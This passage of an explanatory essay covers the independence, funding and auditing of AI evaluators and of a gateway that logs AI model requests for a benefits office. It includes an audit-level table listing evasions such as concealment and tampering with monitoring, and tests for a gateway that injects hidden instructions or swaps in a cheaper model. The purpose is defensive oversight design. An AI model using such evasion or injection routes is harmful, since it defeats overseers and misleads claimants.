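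Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss other sources of money: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that buy AI services. They favour a closer look at insurers and regulators, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But they find little evidence on how these funding arrangements work in practice and don't recommend any of them. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. Its own donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

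METR has a stricter rule. It accepts no donations from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, and in August 2026 it reported raising $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Nevertheless, in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depended on foundations linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the allegation but did not check it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient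 Giving. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also criticised METR's ties to people and investors close to Anthropic.

Even if Bass is right about where the money came from, a donor would benefit only indirectly from a lenient report. METR's dependence on the companies for access is a more immediate concern. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's statement that work with unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

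The consulting firm Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic chose it to place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict.

Ideally, the appeals tribunal or a ministry would pay the recorder for the benefits office from a common budget for all offices. If the office has to pay, it should at least publish the contract so that claimants know whom the recorder works for.

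### Who can dismiss it and what it may publish

A recorder that the developer can dismiss at any time has a reason not to annoy the developer. AI evaluators already work under this kind of pressure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to examine the Astra model before release, but it received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 working days are often necessary. NPR could report these figures because SecureBio had filled in the standard's disclosure form. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate the terms. He wants laws to make outside evaluation compulsory.

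At the end of September, the largest American AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the promise left open who would pay these outsiders, what they could see and whom they would report to. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, a recorder needs people inside the developer who can explain a gap in the log, so the contract should say which staff may speak to the recorder and protect them when they do.

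The office could appoint its gateway for a fixed term and end the contract early only for stated reasons, which it would also send to the tribunal. The developer should have no vote in either decision. When the contract ends, the gateway should hand over the complete log and leave its public key available, because nobody can check the old receipts without that key.

A recorder also needs permission to publish unfavorable findings. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests a workable way to divide decisions about publication. The evaluator would decide on its technical conclusions, and the company could correct errors, supply evidence and point out details that would be dangerous to release. An independent security expert would decide what to leave out. The public version would still have to disclose any omissions, the reasons for them, and whether the company disagrees with the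 findings. For the gateway, this could mean a monthly notice with the number of receipts, the hours of any outage and the number of unexplained gaps. The notice would contain no personal data, and the developer shouldn't be able to block it.

### Who audits the recorder

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading AI companies into AI Assurance Levels (AAL) by how much deception each audit could detect. The costs are their own loose estimates.

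| Level | Duration | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | About $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, and problems in parts nobody sampled |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
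| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion and technical flaws that nobody knows about yet |

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to follow within months, and described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. From AAL-3 upwards, they recommend that someone other than the audited company fund the audit.

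A $300,000 audit would make little sense for a gateway that costs €29 a month, and the levels weren't designed for one. But the last column of the table is still worth asking any supplier about. A certificate based on a few weeks of documents and interviews belongs in the first row, and an office that relies on it is assuming that the supplier isn't lying.

The auditors need supervision as well. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But someone would then have to check that body too. This problem is easier to avoid for a log of requests, because much of the checking doesn't require trust in anyone. The office, the claimant and the developer can each verify signatures and compare log summaries. They need an auditor mainly for what they can't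 see from outside, such as whether the gateway's staff can copy its signing key or keep texts they promised to delete.

### Choosing a recorder for the benefits office

The office could choose its recorder in this order:

1. **Find out who runs it.** The office should reject a gateway that doesn't disclose its owners or the route its requests take. It should also insist on requests through the developer's own account with the provider. The developer can issue a separate access key with a spending limit, and cancel it if the gateway misuses it.
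2. **Limit what it can read.** A notary or a gateway in a secure enclave can do the job without its staff seeing the doctor's letter. If the gateway must handle readable text, it should keep only salted hashes. The office can't verify the deletion, so the developer should also leave out anything the model doesn't need, such as the claimant's identity number.
3. **Require signatures from several independent parties.** One company's signature should not be enough to settle an appeal.
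4. **Give copies to the people who may need them.** The office receives each receipt and salt on the day of the request. The claimant receives a copy with the decision. A claimants' advice service receives the daily summary of the log.
5. **Send test requests, and keep sending them.** A gateway that was honest in January may have a new owner by March.

The third step needs care because a second signature adds little assurance if the second signer only repeats the first signer's claim. For example, three outside logs can confirm the date of the gateway's receipt without confirming that its contents are true.

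For the date, then, several signatures are easy to get. Suppose each log has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 1% chance of being offline when an entry arrives, and these chances are independent:

| Signatures the office requires | Chance that enough logs are dishonest to backdate an entry | Chance that an entry can't get enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One log, no alternatives | 5% | 1% |
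| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 3% |

Requiring two of three logs to agree is better than relying on one log in both respects. The figures are invented, and they are far too optimistic if the three logs belong to one owner, run on one company's servers or use the same faulty software. Brundage and colleagues also require independence at their highest level, where the audit teams may not share any dependencies.

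To vouch for the contents of a request, each signer has to witness the exchange. Three gateways in a row wouldn't achieve this, because the last one could add a sentence after the other two had signed. Two notaries would have to watch the same session, since the model may answer differently the second time. They would need to divide the notary's share of the key between them, which takes more joint computation than using one notary. A more practical combination for claim 0613 is a receipt from the gateway plus a notary on the gateway's connection to the provider. The gateway company and the notary company would then have to collude to hide a changed request.

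### Monthly tests through the gateway

The office can adapt the method Wu and colleagues used on the relays. Each month it puts 25 invented claims into the ordinary queue, five times each, varying the names slightly so that neither the developer nor the gateway recognises them. It then obtains the text of these requests from the developer, checks it against the receipts, and sends the same text straight to the provider on the same day.

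The provider's token count for a request should be the same whether the request is sent directly or through the intermediary. A surplus of thousands of tokens through the intermediary would suggest hidden instructions. Recommendations from the two routes should agree about as often as two sets of direct answers do, and every test claim should have a receipt. If each request is as long as the one for claim 0613, the 250 requests contain about 1.6 million input tokens and would cost around $8 at $5 per million.

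A small surplus should be interpreted more cautiously. Wu and colleagues also found differences of a few hundred tokens in both directions, which may come from different counting methods. A gateway that added only the sentence about old payslips could report the original count and pay for the extra dozen or so tokens itself. The notary on the gateway's connection protects better against this.

Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly flags an honest gateway 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. That chance falls to about 3% if the office repeats a failed test at once, with the same settings and fresh answers from the provider, and acts only when both fail. The office should keep the answers from the first test even if the second one passes, because a gateway that sends only part of its traffic to a cheaper model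 will fail some tests and pass others, a pattern visible only over several months.

If the gateway fails twice in a row, the office should stop using it for new claims and ask for an explanation. The receipt for claim 0613 still has some value, because the office has its own copy from March and the outside logs confirm the date. If a notary witnessed the connection to the provider, the notary's statement doesn't depend on the honesty of the company running the gateway. Without the notary, the tribunal would have to decide how much to trust a company that has since failed its tests.
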